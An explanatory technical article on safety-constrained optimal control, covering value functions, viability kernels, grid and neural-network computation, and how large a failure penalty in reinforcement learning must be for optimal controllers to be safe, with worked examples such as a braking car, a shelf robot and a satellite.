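# Safety-constrained optimal control with neural network value functions and viability kernels

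## What are safety-constrained control, value functions and viability kernels?

Safety-constrained optimal control is the problem of choosing actions so that a system performs a task as well as possible without ever entering a set of failure states. For instance, a warehouse robot should deliver its load quickly but must not drive off the loading dock. Control engineers usually approach the problem with equations of motion and explicit constraints. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from numerical rewards, designers commonly take the cruder approach of subtracting a large penalty from the reward whenever the system fails and hoping that the program learns to avoid failure. Explaining when this works requires two concepts. The value function measures how much reward the system can still collect from each state, and the viability kernel is the set of states from which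 the system can still avoid failure forever.

### Returns and the Bellman identity

A state x describes everything about the system that matters for its future, such as a car's position and speed. At each time step t the system takes an action aₜ and moves to its next state according to a fixed rule f, the dynamics:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, aₜ)

A controller u, called a policy in reinforcement learning, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. If the dynamics are deterministic, the starting state and the controller determine the trajectory, which is the sequence of states that follows.

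Each step also brings a reward r(x, a). The discounted return of controller u from state x adds up the rewards along the trajectory, giving later ones less weight:

G(x, u) = r(x₀, a₀) + γ r(x₁, a₁) + γ² r(x₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) also write it as γ = e^(−1/τ), where τ measures how many steps ahead a reward still carries much weight. When γ is 0.9, τ is about 9.5 steps.

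The value function v(x) is the largest return that any controller can obtain from x. It satisfies an equation that Richard Bellman made the basis of dynamic programming in the 1950s, the Bellman identity:

v(x) = max over a of { r(x, a) + γ v(f(x, a)) }

The best return from state x is the maximum, over actions, of the immediate reward plus the discounted best return from the next state. This identity replaces a search over infinitely long plans with a comparison of single actions.

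Suppose a system has three states, A, B and C, and a discount factor γ = 0.5. In A, the controller can stay for a reward of 1 or go to B for a reward of 0. The only action in B gives a reward of 6 and leads to C, where the system remains with a reward of 0 at every step. Working backwards, we get v(C) = 0 and v(B) = 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 6. Going from A to B is therefore worth 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3. Staying in A forever is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and staying once before going is worth 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. So v(A) = 3, and the optimal controller goes to B immediately.

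Value iteration can find v when there is no obvious end to work back from, as is often the case with more states. It starts from any guess for v and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the identity to every state. Starting from zeros, the value of A in the example becomes 1, then 3, and stays at 3. Each pass shrinks the largest difference between any two guesses to at most γ times its previous size, so the procedure cannot settle on a wrong answer. Mathematicians call such an update a contraction, and Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) stress in *Contract2Reach* that it gives a learning algorithm a single well-defined target to fit.

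### Failure and the viability kernel

The failure set F contains the states that the system must never enter. Checking at every step that the next state lies outside F is not enough to make a controller safe, as the example of a car shows.

Suppose the car drives towards a wall at 20 m/s and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s every second. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. If the wall is 30 m away and the car brakes fully, it covers 17.5 m in the first second and has 12.5 m left. But it is still moving at 15 m/s, so it covers the remaining 12.5 m in the next second of full braking and hits the wall at 10 m/s. The step-by-step check allows full braking at 30 m, where the crash is already unavoidable, and rules out every action only a second later, at 12.5 m.

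The viability kernel K is the set of all states from which some controller can avoid the failure set forever. For the car, K consists of the states with d greater than v²/10, where d is the distance to the wall in metres and v is the speed in metres per second. A state outside K is unviable, even if it has not failed yet. No action leads from an unviable state back into the kernel, because any state that had such an action and had not already failed would itself be viable. From each state in the kernel, at least one action keeps the system in it. Massiani and colleagues therefore describe the kernel as the largest safe set, and call a controller safe if it never fails from any viable state.

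Time to failure is how long a trajectory takes to reach F. From 30 m, it is 1.5 s if the car coasts and 2 s if it brakes fully. From 39.9 m, which is still unviable, full braking delays the crash to 3.8 s. If 20 m/s is the car's top speed, the car can delay failure by at most 4 s from any unviable state. This upper bound over unviable states is T_f. It is much longer for a system that can drift for hours after failure becomes unavoidable, and the penalties needed to deter failure depend heavily on T_f.

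The kernel comes from viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and a group around him developed in Paris. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Viability Theory*, trace the theory to 1976 and to the title of the biologist Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*. They translate "chance" into a rule that permits several futures from one state, and "necessity" into the requirement that the state stay within given constraints. Aubin introduced the viability kernel at a meeting in 1985, according to Aubin and Frankowska (1995), in *The Viability Kernel Algorithm for Computing Value Functions*. He published his own book, also called *Viability Theory*, in 1991. He initially had applications in economics and biology in mind.

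### Computing the kernel on a grid

On a finite set of states the kernel is easy to compute. Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, give the standard algorithm, which goes back to Patrick Saint-Pierre. Start with every state outside F. Delete each state that has no action leading to a remaining state. Repeat until a pass deletes nothing. In symbols:

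K₀ = all states outside F

Kₙ₊₁ = { x in Kₙ : some action a gives f(x, a) in Kₙ }

The procedure must stop because there are finitely many states and every pass except the last deletes at least one. The states that remain form the viability kernel.

The braking car example can be represented on a small grid, with distances in multiples of 2.5 m and speeds of 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 m/s. Once a second, the car chooses either to hold its speed or to slow by 5 m/s. For each speed and pass, the table gives the greatest distance, in metres, at which the algorithm has deleted the state by the end of that pass.

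| Speed | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 m/s | 7.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 m/s | 12.5 | 20 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 20 m/s | 17.5 | 30 | 37.5 | 40 |

A fifth pass changes nothing, and the last column agrees with the formula v²/10. Pass n removes the states from which failure can be delayed by at most n steps, so the state with 30 m to go at 20 m/s, which is two seconds from failure, disappears in pass 2. Stopping early can therefore leave unsafe states in the set. After two passes, the state with 35 m to go at 20 m/s still counts as viable, although the car will crash. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models*, a 2009 paper on discrete-time systems, treats these intermediate sets as approximations of the kernel from above.

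Every move in the car example lands exactly on a grid point, but in most systems moves land between points and the algorithm has to round. Saint-Pierre's method enlarges the set of possible next states so that it always contains at least one grid point. The result converges to the true kernel as the grid gets finer, but on any given grid it generally includes some states that are not viable, as *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) explains. Liniger and Lygeros excluded such states by treating the rounding error as a worst-case disturbance and keeping only the states from which the car could stay safe whatever the error.

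### Why networks replace grids

Liniger and Lygeros computed viability kernels for a miniature race car that had to stay on its track. They first simplified the car's model from six state variables to four: two for position, one for heading and one for a choice among 129 steady combinations of speed and turning rate. The computation took about five hours (17,957 s) on the coarser of their two main grids, which had 65.5 million points, and twelve hours on the finer, which had 157 million. With the worst-case treatment of rounding, it took more than four and a half days on the finer grid.

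Only about 35 per cent of the grid points on the track were viable, so from most combinations of position, heading and speed the simplified car was bound to leave the track. In simulation, a planner that used the coarse kernel kept the car on the track for all 10,000 time steps, while a planner without it left the track in 10 of them. The planner with the kernel was also slightly faster, averaging 8.57 s per lap against 8.77 s.

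But the number of grid points multiplies with every variable added. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) used 81 points per axis, or 531,441 points in total, to obtain a reference solution for a three-dimensional problem in which two aircraft must not collide. The same resolution for the 13-dimensional quadrotor in their tests would need about 6 × 10²⁴ points, far more than any computer can store. Value iteration has the same problem, since it also needs one number per grid point. Massiani and colleagues kept their numerical example, a satellite with a radial thruster, to two dimensions and a grid of 401 × 301 states.

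A neural network avoids the need for the table. It takes a state's coordinates as input and returns an estimated value. Its adjustable weights may number in the thousands or millions, but their number does not multiply with each new dimension. According to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), the memory and computation needed for training in DeepReach, a widely used method, depend mainly on how complicated the value function is. Lee and colleagues used such networks to learn which states are safe in a 40-dimensional system, and *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) did so in benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions.

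A trained neural network almost always leaves some error in the value function at most states. A grid that is too coarse can also mislabel states, but refining it reduces the error predictably. Givens and colleagues point out that ordinary training penalises errors in both directions equally. The network can therefore label an unsafe state as safe just as easily as the reverse.

### The constrained problem and the penalised problem

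With the kernel defined, the task from the beginning takes a precise form. The constrained problem is to find the best controller among the safe ones:

maximise the average of G(x, u) over starting states x in K, using only safe controllers u

The problem excludes starting states outside the kernel K because no controller can keep the system safe when it starts there. If we knew K, we could solve the problem by removing every action that leaves it and running value iteration on the remaining actions, but K is unknown for large systems.

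Penalties offer a way round. Let t_f be the time at which the trajectory from x under controller u enters F. The discounted risk is

ρ(x, u) = γ^(t_f), or 0 if the trajectory never enters F

so it is zero exactly when failure never occurs, and an early failure counts for more than a late one. The penalised problem drops the restriction to safe controllers and charges a fixed penalty p for failing:

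Vₚ(x) = max over all controllers u of { G(x, u) − p ρ(x, u) }

The system receives the penalty once, when it enters F, and then stops. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a modified reward, so a designer can apply a standard algorithm without knowing the kernel.

In the three-state example, let C be the failure set. B is then unviable because its only action leads to C, and the kernel contains only A. The only solution to the constrained problem is to stay in A, which gives a return of 2. Staying never incurs the penalty, so its penalised return is also 2. Going from A reaches C after two steps, so its discounted risk is 0.5² = 0.25 and its penalised return is 3 − 0.25p. With p = 2 this is 2.5, so the optimal controller still goes to C. With p = 12 it is 0, so the optimal controller stays in A.

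Massiani and colleagues proved that if the value function is exact and the time to failure from unviable states has an upper bound, some finite penalty ensures, as 12 does here, that every controller that solves the penalised problem also solves the constrained one. They left open what happens when neural networks represent the value function or the controller.

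## When does penalising failure give a controller that is both safe and optimal?

The penalty of 12 worked in the three-state example because it made going to C less valuable than staying in A. Massiani and colleagues generalised this comparison in a theorem about deterministic systems with bounded rewards. The theorem's most demanding assumption, that the time to failure has an upper bound, does not hold in many standard models of physical systems.

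### Safe value functions and the zeroth-order condition

A penalised problem can have several optimal controllers, and a learning algorithm may return any of them. Massiani and colleagues therefore call Vₚ a safe value function only if every one of its optimal controllers is safe and solves the constrained problem. With p = 4 in the three-state example, staying in A and going to B are both worth 2, so one optimal controller is safe and another fails. V₄ is therefore not a safe value function, but Vₚ is for any p above 4.

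Checking the definition directly would mean examining every optimal controller, but there is a test that only compares values. Let V(x) be the best return that a safe controller can obtain from a viable state x. In continuous time, Vₚ is a safe value function if

sup of Vₚ over unviable states < inf of V over viable states

Here sup and inf are the least upper bound and the greatest lower bound, which serve as maximum and minimum when no state attains them. So every unviable state must have a lower value than every viable one, by at least some fixed positive margin. This is called the zeroth-order condition because it compares the values themselves rather than their rates of change.

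Discrete time needs a correction, because the action that takes the system out of the kernel earns a reward of its own. Suppose that going from A to B paid 10 instead of 0. With p = 12, B is worth 6 − 0.5 × 12 = 0 and staying in A is worth 2, so the plain comparison holds. Yet leaving A is worth 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 10. The discrete-time condition therefore includes the rewards:

R_out + γ sup Vₚ < R_in + γ inf V

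R_in is the smallest reward for any action that keeps a viable state in the kernel, and R_out is the largest reward for any other action. In continuous time the correction disappears, since a bounded reward collected only for an instant adds nothing.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the original example, R_in is 1 and R_out is 6 (the reward for going from B to C), so the condition holds only for penalties above 28, although any penalty above 4 gives a safe value function. The gap arises because R_out counts rewards in states that are already unviable, while the proof needs only the rewards for actions that leave the kernel. Here that reward is 0, and setting R_out = 0 lowers the condition's threshold to exactly 4.

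### Why some finite penalty is enough

Take the unviable states first. Assume that every trajectory from an unviable state fails within T_f steps, whatever the controller does, and let R be the largest size of any reward, positive or negative. The rewards before failure then add up to at most R/(1 − γ), and the discounted risk is at least γ^(T_f). So for every unviable state

Vₚ(x) ≤ R/(1 − γ) − p γ^(T_f)

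A single, large enough penalty p lowers this bound, and therefore the value of every unviable state, below any chosen level. Without an upper limit on the time to failure, some unviable states would fail so late that discounting would make the penalty negligible, and no single p would lower all of their values enough.

From each viable state, some safe controller never incurs the penalty and achieves a return of at least −R/(1 − γ), so V stays at or above that value inside the kernel however large p is. As p grows, one side of the zeroth-order condition falls while the other stays fixed, so some finite penalty satisfies the condition.

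It remains to show that the condition rules out failing controllers. Take a viable state x and a controller that fails from it. Since the trajectory cannot return to the kernel after leaving it, it has a last viable state, which it reaches at some time T. Let I be the discounted reward it has collected by then. Its next action leaves the kernel, so its penalised return is at most

I + γ^T (R_out + γ sup Vₚ)

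A safe alternative copies the failing controller until time T. It then takes an action that stays in the kernel, which every viable state has, and continues with the best safe controller from the state it reaches. Its return is at least

I + γ^T (R_in + γ inf V)

This is the larger of the two by the zeroth-order condition. Every failing controller is therefore worse than some safe one, so all optimal controllers of the penalised problem are safe. Safe controllers incur no penalty, so the best of them also solve the constrained problem.

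Suppose the braking car is 65 m from the wall at 20 m/s and its controller never brakes. After one second it is 45 m away and still viable, since it needs 40 m to stop. After two seconds it is 25 m away and a crash is unavoidable. The safe alternative also holds its speed for the first second, then brakes fully and stops 5 m short of the wall.

The argument assumes exact values and unrestricted controllers. The lower bound on the safe alternative uses the Bellman identity, which implies that V(x) is at least the reward for any action that stays in the kernel plus the discounted value of the next state. Applying this inequality once for each of the T + 1 actions gives the bound. The alternative itself exists only if a designer can choose the action in each state independently, so that changing it in the last viable state does not make the controller worse elsewhere. A neural network's outputs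 in different states depend on the same weights, so changing one usually changes others. The upper bound on the failing controller needs only the definition of Vₚ as a maximum.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, reached a similar result by comparing actions instead of states. They too assume that failure follows within a fixed number of steps once it is unavoidable, and they penalise every step after failure. After an unsafe action, the controller can receive the largest reward for only a limited time before being penalised forever, while after a safe action it can receive at least the smallest reward forever. With a large enough penalty, every safe action is therefore worth more than every unsafe one in the same state, so an optimal controller never takes an unsafe one. However, their bound on the penalty allows one step too few before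 failure, because they count steps from the unsafe action, while their assumption is about the number of steps from the state that action leads to.

### Larger penalties and recovering the kernel

Raising the penalty beyond the threshold does not change the exact solution, because it lowers the penalised return of failing controllers and leaves the return of safe ones unchanged. In the three-state example, the value of A is 2 whether p is 12 or 12 million. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, describe the discounted risk as an exact penalty function, meaning that a finite penalty recovers the constrained solution itself, whereas many other penalties only approach it in the limit. The theorem also extends to systems that can continue after failing. These systems need a larger penalty because they can still collect rewards, but discounting limits those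 rewards.

The values also reveal the kernel. If the zeroth-order condition holds, the values of viable and unviable states do not overlap, and a single cut-off α separates them:

K = { x : Vₚ(x) ≥ α }, for any α above sup Vₚ (unviable states) and up to inf V (viable states)

Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf that runs from x = 0 to x = 1. It drives at speeds up to 0.2, and if it crosses the edge at 0, it falls and breaks one time unit later. The reward rate is −1 on the shelf, 0 at the far end and +1 during the fall, so without a penalty the robot can gain reward by driving off. With τ = 1 and p = 10, their formulas give a value of −0.99 at the edge and −3.05 just beyond it. Any cut-off between these values recovers the shelf exactly, while a cut-off of 0 would reject the whole shelf except the far end.

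In discrete time, their general formula refers to the actions that keep the system in the kernel, and a designer does not know these actions in advance. They obtain the simpler test Vₚ(x) ≥ α under an extra assumption. The Bellman identity gives the same test without an extra assumption, for states that have not yet failed and for α between the two sides of the discrete-time condition. An unviable state has a value of at most the left-hand side, because all of its actions lead to unviable states, and a viable state has a value of at least the right-hand side.

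Even when a value function is safe, there may be no cut-off α that separates viable states from unviable ones. With a penalty of p = 5 in the three-state example, the only optimal controller stays in A. But A has value 2, and the unviable state B has a higher value, 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 3.5, so no cut-off includes A but excludes B.

Even when a cut-off exists, the range of values that work can be very narrow. In the satellite example, failure means crashing or drifting out of radio range. With a reward of 0 everywhere, any positive penalty makes the value negative exactly where failure is unavoidable, so a cut-off of α = 0 recovers the kernel. The usable range ran only from −0.0054 to 0, because discounting shrinks the penalty almost to zero for the failures that take longest. Massiani and colleagues then gave negative rewards for high speed and for thrust, which lowered values inside the kernel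 as well, and the cut-off had to lie between −4.54 and −4.53. A cut-off of 0 now included only part of the kernel, and it may be impossible to keep the satellite inside that part.

### When the time to failure has no bound

On a finite set of states, the time to failure from an unviable state is always bounded. A trajectory from such a state cannot visit the same state twice before failing, because a controller could then repeat the loop forever and never fail. The trajectory therefore fails within as many steps as there are states.

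Continuous systems are harder. Engineers usually assume the dynamics are Lipschitz, which means that for some constant L, shifting the state by a small distance changes its velocity by at most L times that distance. The distance between two trajectories under the same actions then grows by a factor of at most e^(Lt) in time t. Suppose a safe trajectory always stays at least 1 away from the failure set, and an unviable state lies ε away from the trajectory's starting point. Taking the same actions from the unviable state avoids failure for at least ln(1/ε)/L, which grows without limit as ε shrinks. Massiani and colleagues conclude that both the bounded time to failure and the zeroth-order condition require dynamics that are not Lipschitz.

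The braking car shows that this is too strong. Its equations of motion are linear and therefore Lipschitz, yet from any unviable state it crashes within 4 s, whatever the control. The argument from nearby trajectories does not apply because a car that barely manages to stop comes to rest at the wall, with no distance between it and the failure set. *On Barriers in State and Input Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (De Doná and Lévine, 2013) discusses a similar particle with limited force and shows that trajectories along the kernel's boundary are tangent to the constraint where they reach it, as the stopping car's is. The value can also jump in problems that end when the system leaves a region. *On the Continuity of Stochastic Exit Time Control Problems* (2009) contains a deterministic example whose value jumps at every point of a parabola.

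The conflict is real for systems that can hover at the edge of the kernel, far from the failure set. Let a position x follow

dx/dt = x + u, with 0 ≤ u ≤ 1

and let failure be x ≥ 1. At x = 0 the controller can stay put by choosing u = 0. From any positive x the system drifts to failure, and the longest possible delay is ln(1/x): 6.9 time units from x = 0.001 and 13.8 from x = 0.000001. The kernel is therefore x ≤ 0, and T_f is infinite. Let the reward rate be x between 0 and 1, and 0 below that, so that every safe controller earns 0.

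With τ = 0.5, drifting to failure from a small positive x brings a reward of x − x² and a discounted risk of x². The penalised return is

x − (1 + p) x²

which is positive whenever x is below 1/(1 + p). A short push from 0 reaches such a point at no cost. Whatever the penalty, some controller that leaves the kernel beats every safe one, so no finite penalty gives a safe value function.

With τ = 2, the return from drifting becomes 2(√x − x) − p√x, which is negative for every positive x once p is at least 2. Pushing towards failure lowers it further. A penalty of 2 is therefore enough, even though the time to failure is still unbounded, so a bounded time to failure is sufficient but not necessary. The zeroth-order condition fails because the values of unviable states rise to 0, the value of every viable state, near the boundary. In this system, a finite penalty works if discounting is slower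 than the drift away from 0. Otherwise, the discounted penalty shrinks too quickly as x approaches the boundary.

Replacing the continuous states with a grid makes the assumption hold, but only formally. Massiani and colleagues note that their satellite example violates it in continuous time and satisfies it trivially on the grid. In the drifting example with τ = 0.5, suppose the smallest possible step out of the kernel has size h. Then any penalty above 1/h − 1 is enough. This threshold is 99 for h = 0.01 and 999 for h = 0.001, so a penalty that works on one grid may fail on a finer one.

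### Walking robots and landing bees

Massiani and colleagues answer the objection by distinguishing between using a model for control and using it to predict the time to failure. They argue that Lipschitz models are useful for control because a controller normally stays well inside the kernel. The same models often predict the time to failure badly, since that depends on what happens at the kernel's edge.

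Their first example is the linear inverted pendulum, a standard model of two-legged walking. The region from which the walker can come to a stop within N steps extends to a distance

d_N = ℓ (q + q² + … + q^N)

where ℓ is the longest possible step and q is a number below 1 that depends on how quickly the walker can swing a leg. If q is 0.5, the border lies at 0.5ℓ for one step and 0.75ℓ for two, and it approaches ℓ as N grows. Close to the limit, the model predicts walkers that need any number of steps to stop, and others that take any number of steps to fall although the fall is unavoidable. Experience contradicts this. According to numerical studies that they cite, a walker that can avoid falling at all can stop within two steps, and they report that practice with real robots agrees.

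The other example is a landing honeybee, which slows down in proportion to its distance from the surface. In *Visual guidance of honeybees approaching a vertical landing surface*, the bees' average speed is about 3.26 times the remaining distance per second. A bee following this rule from 20 cm away comes within 1 cm in 0.9 s but never arrives. Real bees land because their outstretched legs touch the surface before the body reaches it. The smooth approach is also partly a product of averaging, at least in bumblebees. Goyal, van Leeuwen and Muijres (2022), in *Bumblebees land rapidly by intermittently accelerating and decelerating toward the surface*, analysed 10,005 landings and found that bumblebees also speed up in bursts on the way in.

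The examples make a bounded time to failure plausible for many physical systems, but do not prove it for any particular model. A designer who trains a controller in a Lipschitz simulator solves the penalised problem for that simulator, including any states where it predicts endless hovering. The theorem gives no guarantee there, even if the real machine would fail promptly. Massiani and colleagues suggest approximating such a model with hybrid dynamics, which switch between equations of motion. They do not show that a controller that is safe in the approximation is safe in the original model.

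### Continuous value functions

The zeroth-order condition cannot hold if the value function is continuous across the kernel's boundary, as it is in the drifting example. Massiani and colleagues expected that conditions on how quickly values change near the boundary could replace it, but left these conditions as an open problem. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues did not address this problem in their later work, because they proved their results for finite sets of states and actions.

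Research on optimal control has mostly studied continuity through the inward-pointing condition, which requires that at every point on the boundary of the allowed region, some action moves the system back inside. Every allowed state is then viable. *An algorithmic guide for finite-dimensional optimal control problems* (2022) explains that, under this condition, each trajectory that breaks the constraint has a permitted one close to it, which makes the constrained value function continuous inside the region. *Control problems on infinite horizon subject to time-dependent pure state constraints* (2023) gives conditions under which the value function is even Lipschitz when the constraints change over time.

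Kim, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration*, study penalties under the inward-pointing condition, Lipschitz dynamics and a discount rate greater than the Lipschitz constant, as in the drifting example with τ = 0.5. Their penalty accumulates while the state is outside the allowed region, at a rate proportional to its distance from the region, up to a maximum. As the penalty is scaled up without limit, the penalised values converge to the constrained values at every allowed state. They note that a penalty of any finite size still permits excursions outside the region.

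This does not contradict the theorem of Massiani and colleagues, because the two penalties treat small violations differently. A brief, shallow excursion incurs almost no running penalty, while a fixed penalty for leaving the region is the same however small the excursion. Under the inward-pointing condition, the only unviable states are those that have already failed, so a large enough fixed penalty immediately satisfies the zeroth-order condition.

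*Exact Penalty Functions for Optimal Control Problems II* (2019) also found that whether a penalty is exact depends on how it measures violations. For linear systems with convex state constraints, a finite penalty on the largest violation along the trajectory is exact if some trajectory satisfies the constraints with a margin. A finite penalty on the total violation over time can be exact only if the problem has suitable Lagrange multipliers.

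The drifting system does not meet the inward-pointing condition, because it has unviable states between the kernel and the failure set and no action at x = 1 points inward. For such systems, finding a general test of whether a finite penalty is enough remains an open problem.

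## How large must the penalty be?

The proof that some finite penalty is enough also shows how to calculate one. For systems with an upper bound on the time to failure, Massiani and colleagues give a formula for a penalty threshold p*. Designers can rarely calculate p* exactly, but the formula shows which features of a task make failure hard to deter and which of those they can change.

### The threshold formula

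In continuous time, every penalty above the following value gives a safe value function:

p* = (R_U τ − inf V) e^(T_f/τ) − R_U τ

R_U is the largest reward rate in any unviable state. As before, inf V is the worst value inside the kernel, T_f the longest time to failure and τ the planning horizon. Moving terms around makes the formula easier to interpret:

(p* + R_U τ) e^(−T_f/τ) = R_U τ − inf V

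A reward rate of R_U that lasted forever would be worth R_U τ, so the right-hand side is the most that the system could gain by leaving the kernel if it never failed. The left-hand side is the loss from failure, which equals this gain at the threshold. The loss consists of the penalty and the rest of the reward stream, both discounted by a factor of e^(−T_f/τ) when failure is T_f away.

Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the threshold by ten, so a penalty is only large or small relative to the rewards. The time to failure T_f matters much more, because p* + R_U τ grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, each time T_f grows by one planning horizon.

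In discrete time the formula is

p* = [ R_U (1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − inf V ] / γ^(T_f)

The first term is the most reward the system can collect up to the moment of failure. The second is the zeroth-order condition's correction for rewards collected on the way out of the kernel. In the three-state example, R_U and R_out are 6, R_in is 1, inf V is 2, T_f is 1 and γ is 0.5. The formula gives (9 + 10 − 2)/0.5 = 34, whereas the zeroth-order condition holds for penalties above 28 and the optimal controller is safe for penalties above 4. The formula gives 34 rather than 28 because it counts another reward of 6 in the failure state, where the actual reward is 0. A penalty above p* is always enough, but it may be several times larger than necessary.

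The worst value inside the kernel, inf V, is also hard to obtain, because computing it exactly requires solving the constrained problem on a kernel that is usually unknown.

### The shelf robot and the planning horizon

For the robot on the shelf with τ = 1, inf V is −0.99. This is the value at the edge, from which the robot needs five time units to reach the far end. R_U τ is 1, because falling brings a reward rate of +1.

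If the fall takes one time unit, the threshold is 1.99 × 2.72 − 1, or about 4.4. If it takes five, the threshold is 1.99 × 148.4 − 1, or about 294. The increase comes entirely from the longer delay between the mistake and the penalty, since the robot, the shelf and the reward rates are the same in both cases.

The formula is exact for this system. A penalty slightly below the threshold fails only from some starting points. With a one-unit fall and no penalty, driving off the shelf is the better choice anywhere within 0.55 of the edge. A penalty of 4 reduces this distance to 0.32, and 4.4 reduces it to 0.07. A designer who tested the controller with a penalty of 4.4 from a few random positions could easily conclude that it was safe.

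The threshold also depends on the planning horizon:

| τ | Threshold, T_f = 1 | Threshold, T_f = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 59 | 29 billion |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 22,025 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 295 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 45 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 13 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 10.3 |

A short horizon heavily discounts future penalties. When the horizon τ is 0.2, a penalty one time unit away keeps only 0.7 per cent of its size, so the penalty must be 59 to offset a reward of 0.4 for unsafe behaviour.

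A long horizon causes a different problem. In the column for T_f = 1, the threshold reaches its minimum of 4.24 near τ = 1.45 and then rises towards 6. With almost no discounting, a robot that falls at the edge avoids the whole cost of driving to the far end, which is 5, and gains 1 from the fall, so the penalty must exceed the sum of the two. With a shorter horizon, much of that drive is too far in the future to count. Massiani and colleagues conclude more generally that lengthening the horizon can encourage failure if rewards inside the kernel are negative.

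The second column has no such rise, because the benefit of seeing the penalty sooner outweighs the cost of the drive at every horizon. Differentiating the threshold shows the rise occurs on this shelf only if driving to the far end takes more than 1 + √2 (about 2.4) times as long as falling. A designer who does not know these times should worry about the short horizon first, because its effect is exponential.

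Another remedy is to apply the penalty sooner. If a sensor ended the episode and triggered the penalty when the robot crossed the edge, T_f would be zero and the threshold would drop to 0.99, however long the fall. Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the first unviable state whenever one leads to another. The sensor must react only to unviable states, because also reacting to states from which the robot could recover would rule out some safe controllers, perhaps including the best one.

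### The satellite and the design of rewards

The satellite example shows how much the penalty threshold can differ between rewards that all look reasonable. The satellite crashes at a distance of 1 from the planet and loses radio contact at 15. Massiani and colleagues changed only the reward between runs of value iteration, keeping one-second steps and a discount factor of 0.6.

If the reward is zero everywhere, any positive penalty is enough, because the satellite gains nothing by leaving the kernel. The same is true if the only reward is 1 at the target point, at distance 10 with zero radial speed, because a satellite that is bound to fail can never collect that reward.

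They then made the reward less sparse, as designers often do to help a learning algorithm. The satellite received 1 at every step it spent within a distance of 1 from the target, whatever its speed. The required penalty was now 111, because a satellite that passes the target at high speed before crashing also collects the reward. With a penalty of 1, some states from which a crash was unavoidable had higher values than some viable states.

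At each step, the other reward subtracted the square of the satellite's thrust, plus 1 if its speed was 2 or more. This time the problem came from states inside the kernel. Some viable states require hard braking at high speed, so they had lower values than states from which the satellite would soon fail, and the penalty had to reach 136.

Both penalties are about a hundred times the size of the rewards, mostly because of the discount factor. With zero rewards and a penalty of 1, the best unviable state had a value of −0.0054, which corresponds to a delay of roughly ten steps before the penalty at γ = 0.6. Discounting shrinks that penalty to about half a per cent of its size, so a penalty must be very large to offset even one reward of 1. It takes penalties of 111 and 136 to give every unviable state a lower value than every viable one, but a smaller penalty might have been enough to make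 the optimal controllers safe.

The two cases suggest where to put rewards. Giving positive rewards in viable states, or negative rewards in unviable ones, never makes leaving the kernel more attractive, although it may change which safe controller is best. Positive rewards in unviable states and negative rewards in viable ones both raise the threshold. Designers seldom know the whole kernel, but they often know some states that belong to it and can restrict positive rewards to those. For the satellite, they would reward proximity to the target only at low speed.

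Negative rewards inside the kernel are harder to avoid, because many tasks need to limit time or energy use. With these rewards, a value of 0 can no longer serve as the cut-off for the kernel. It still can with the proximity reward if the penalty is large enough, because no safe controller then has a return below 0.

A constant added to every reward before failure has an effect that is easy to work out. Suppose the system earns an extra b per unit of time for as long as it has not failed. A controller that never fails gains bτ, and one that fails loses the part of this sum that would have come after failure, which is bτ times its discounted risk. Apart from a constant, its penalised return becomes

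G(x, u) − (p + bτ) ρ(x, u)

The bonus therefore has the same effect as a penalty of bτ, and it leaves the ranking of safe controllers unchanged. This is why Thomas and colleagues removed the usual "alive bonus" from their simulated walking tasks, where it would have implicitly rewarded not falling. A negative reward at every step, which designers often add so that a system finishes sooner, has the opposite effect. With γ = 0.99, a reward of −1 per step cancels a penalty of 100. With the satellite's discount factor of 0.6, the same reward cancels a penalty of only 2.5, which is small compared with a threshold of 111.

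### A bound that needs only the range of rewards

Thomas and colleagues avoid the unknown inf V by assuming the worst about the rewards. Let r_min and r_max be the smallest and largest possible rewards, and let H be the largest number of rewards the system can receive between an unsafe action and failure, including the reward for the action itself. After failure, the system stays in the same state forever and incurs a penalty C at every step.

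After an unsafe action, the system receives at most r_max for H steps and −C from then on, so its return is at most

[ r_max (1 − γ^H) − C γ^H ] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action it can avoid failure forever, which is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is certain to be better if the first expression is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

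H is T_f + 1, which includes the step that Thomas and colleagues left out.

The charge C applies at every step after failure and p applies only once, so C must be converted to its total at the moment of failure, C/(1 − γ), before the two can be compared. With rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the bound is 1.21 per step, which is equivalent to a single penalty of 121. A designer who took 1.21 from one paper and used it as the single penalty in an algorithm that stops at failure would set the penalty 100 times too small.

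On a common scale, the two results are nearly the same. If we replace the specific rewards in the discrete formula of Massiani and colleagues with r_max and r_min, and inf V with r_min/(1 − γ), we get the bound of Thomas and colleagues plus r_max. The extra r_max is the reward in the failure state, which only Massiani and colleagues count. In the three-state example, where rewards lie between 0 and 6 and H is 2, the bound of Thomas and colleagues is 18 per step, or 36 as a single penalty, compared with 34 from the threshold formula.

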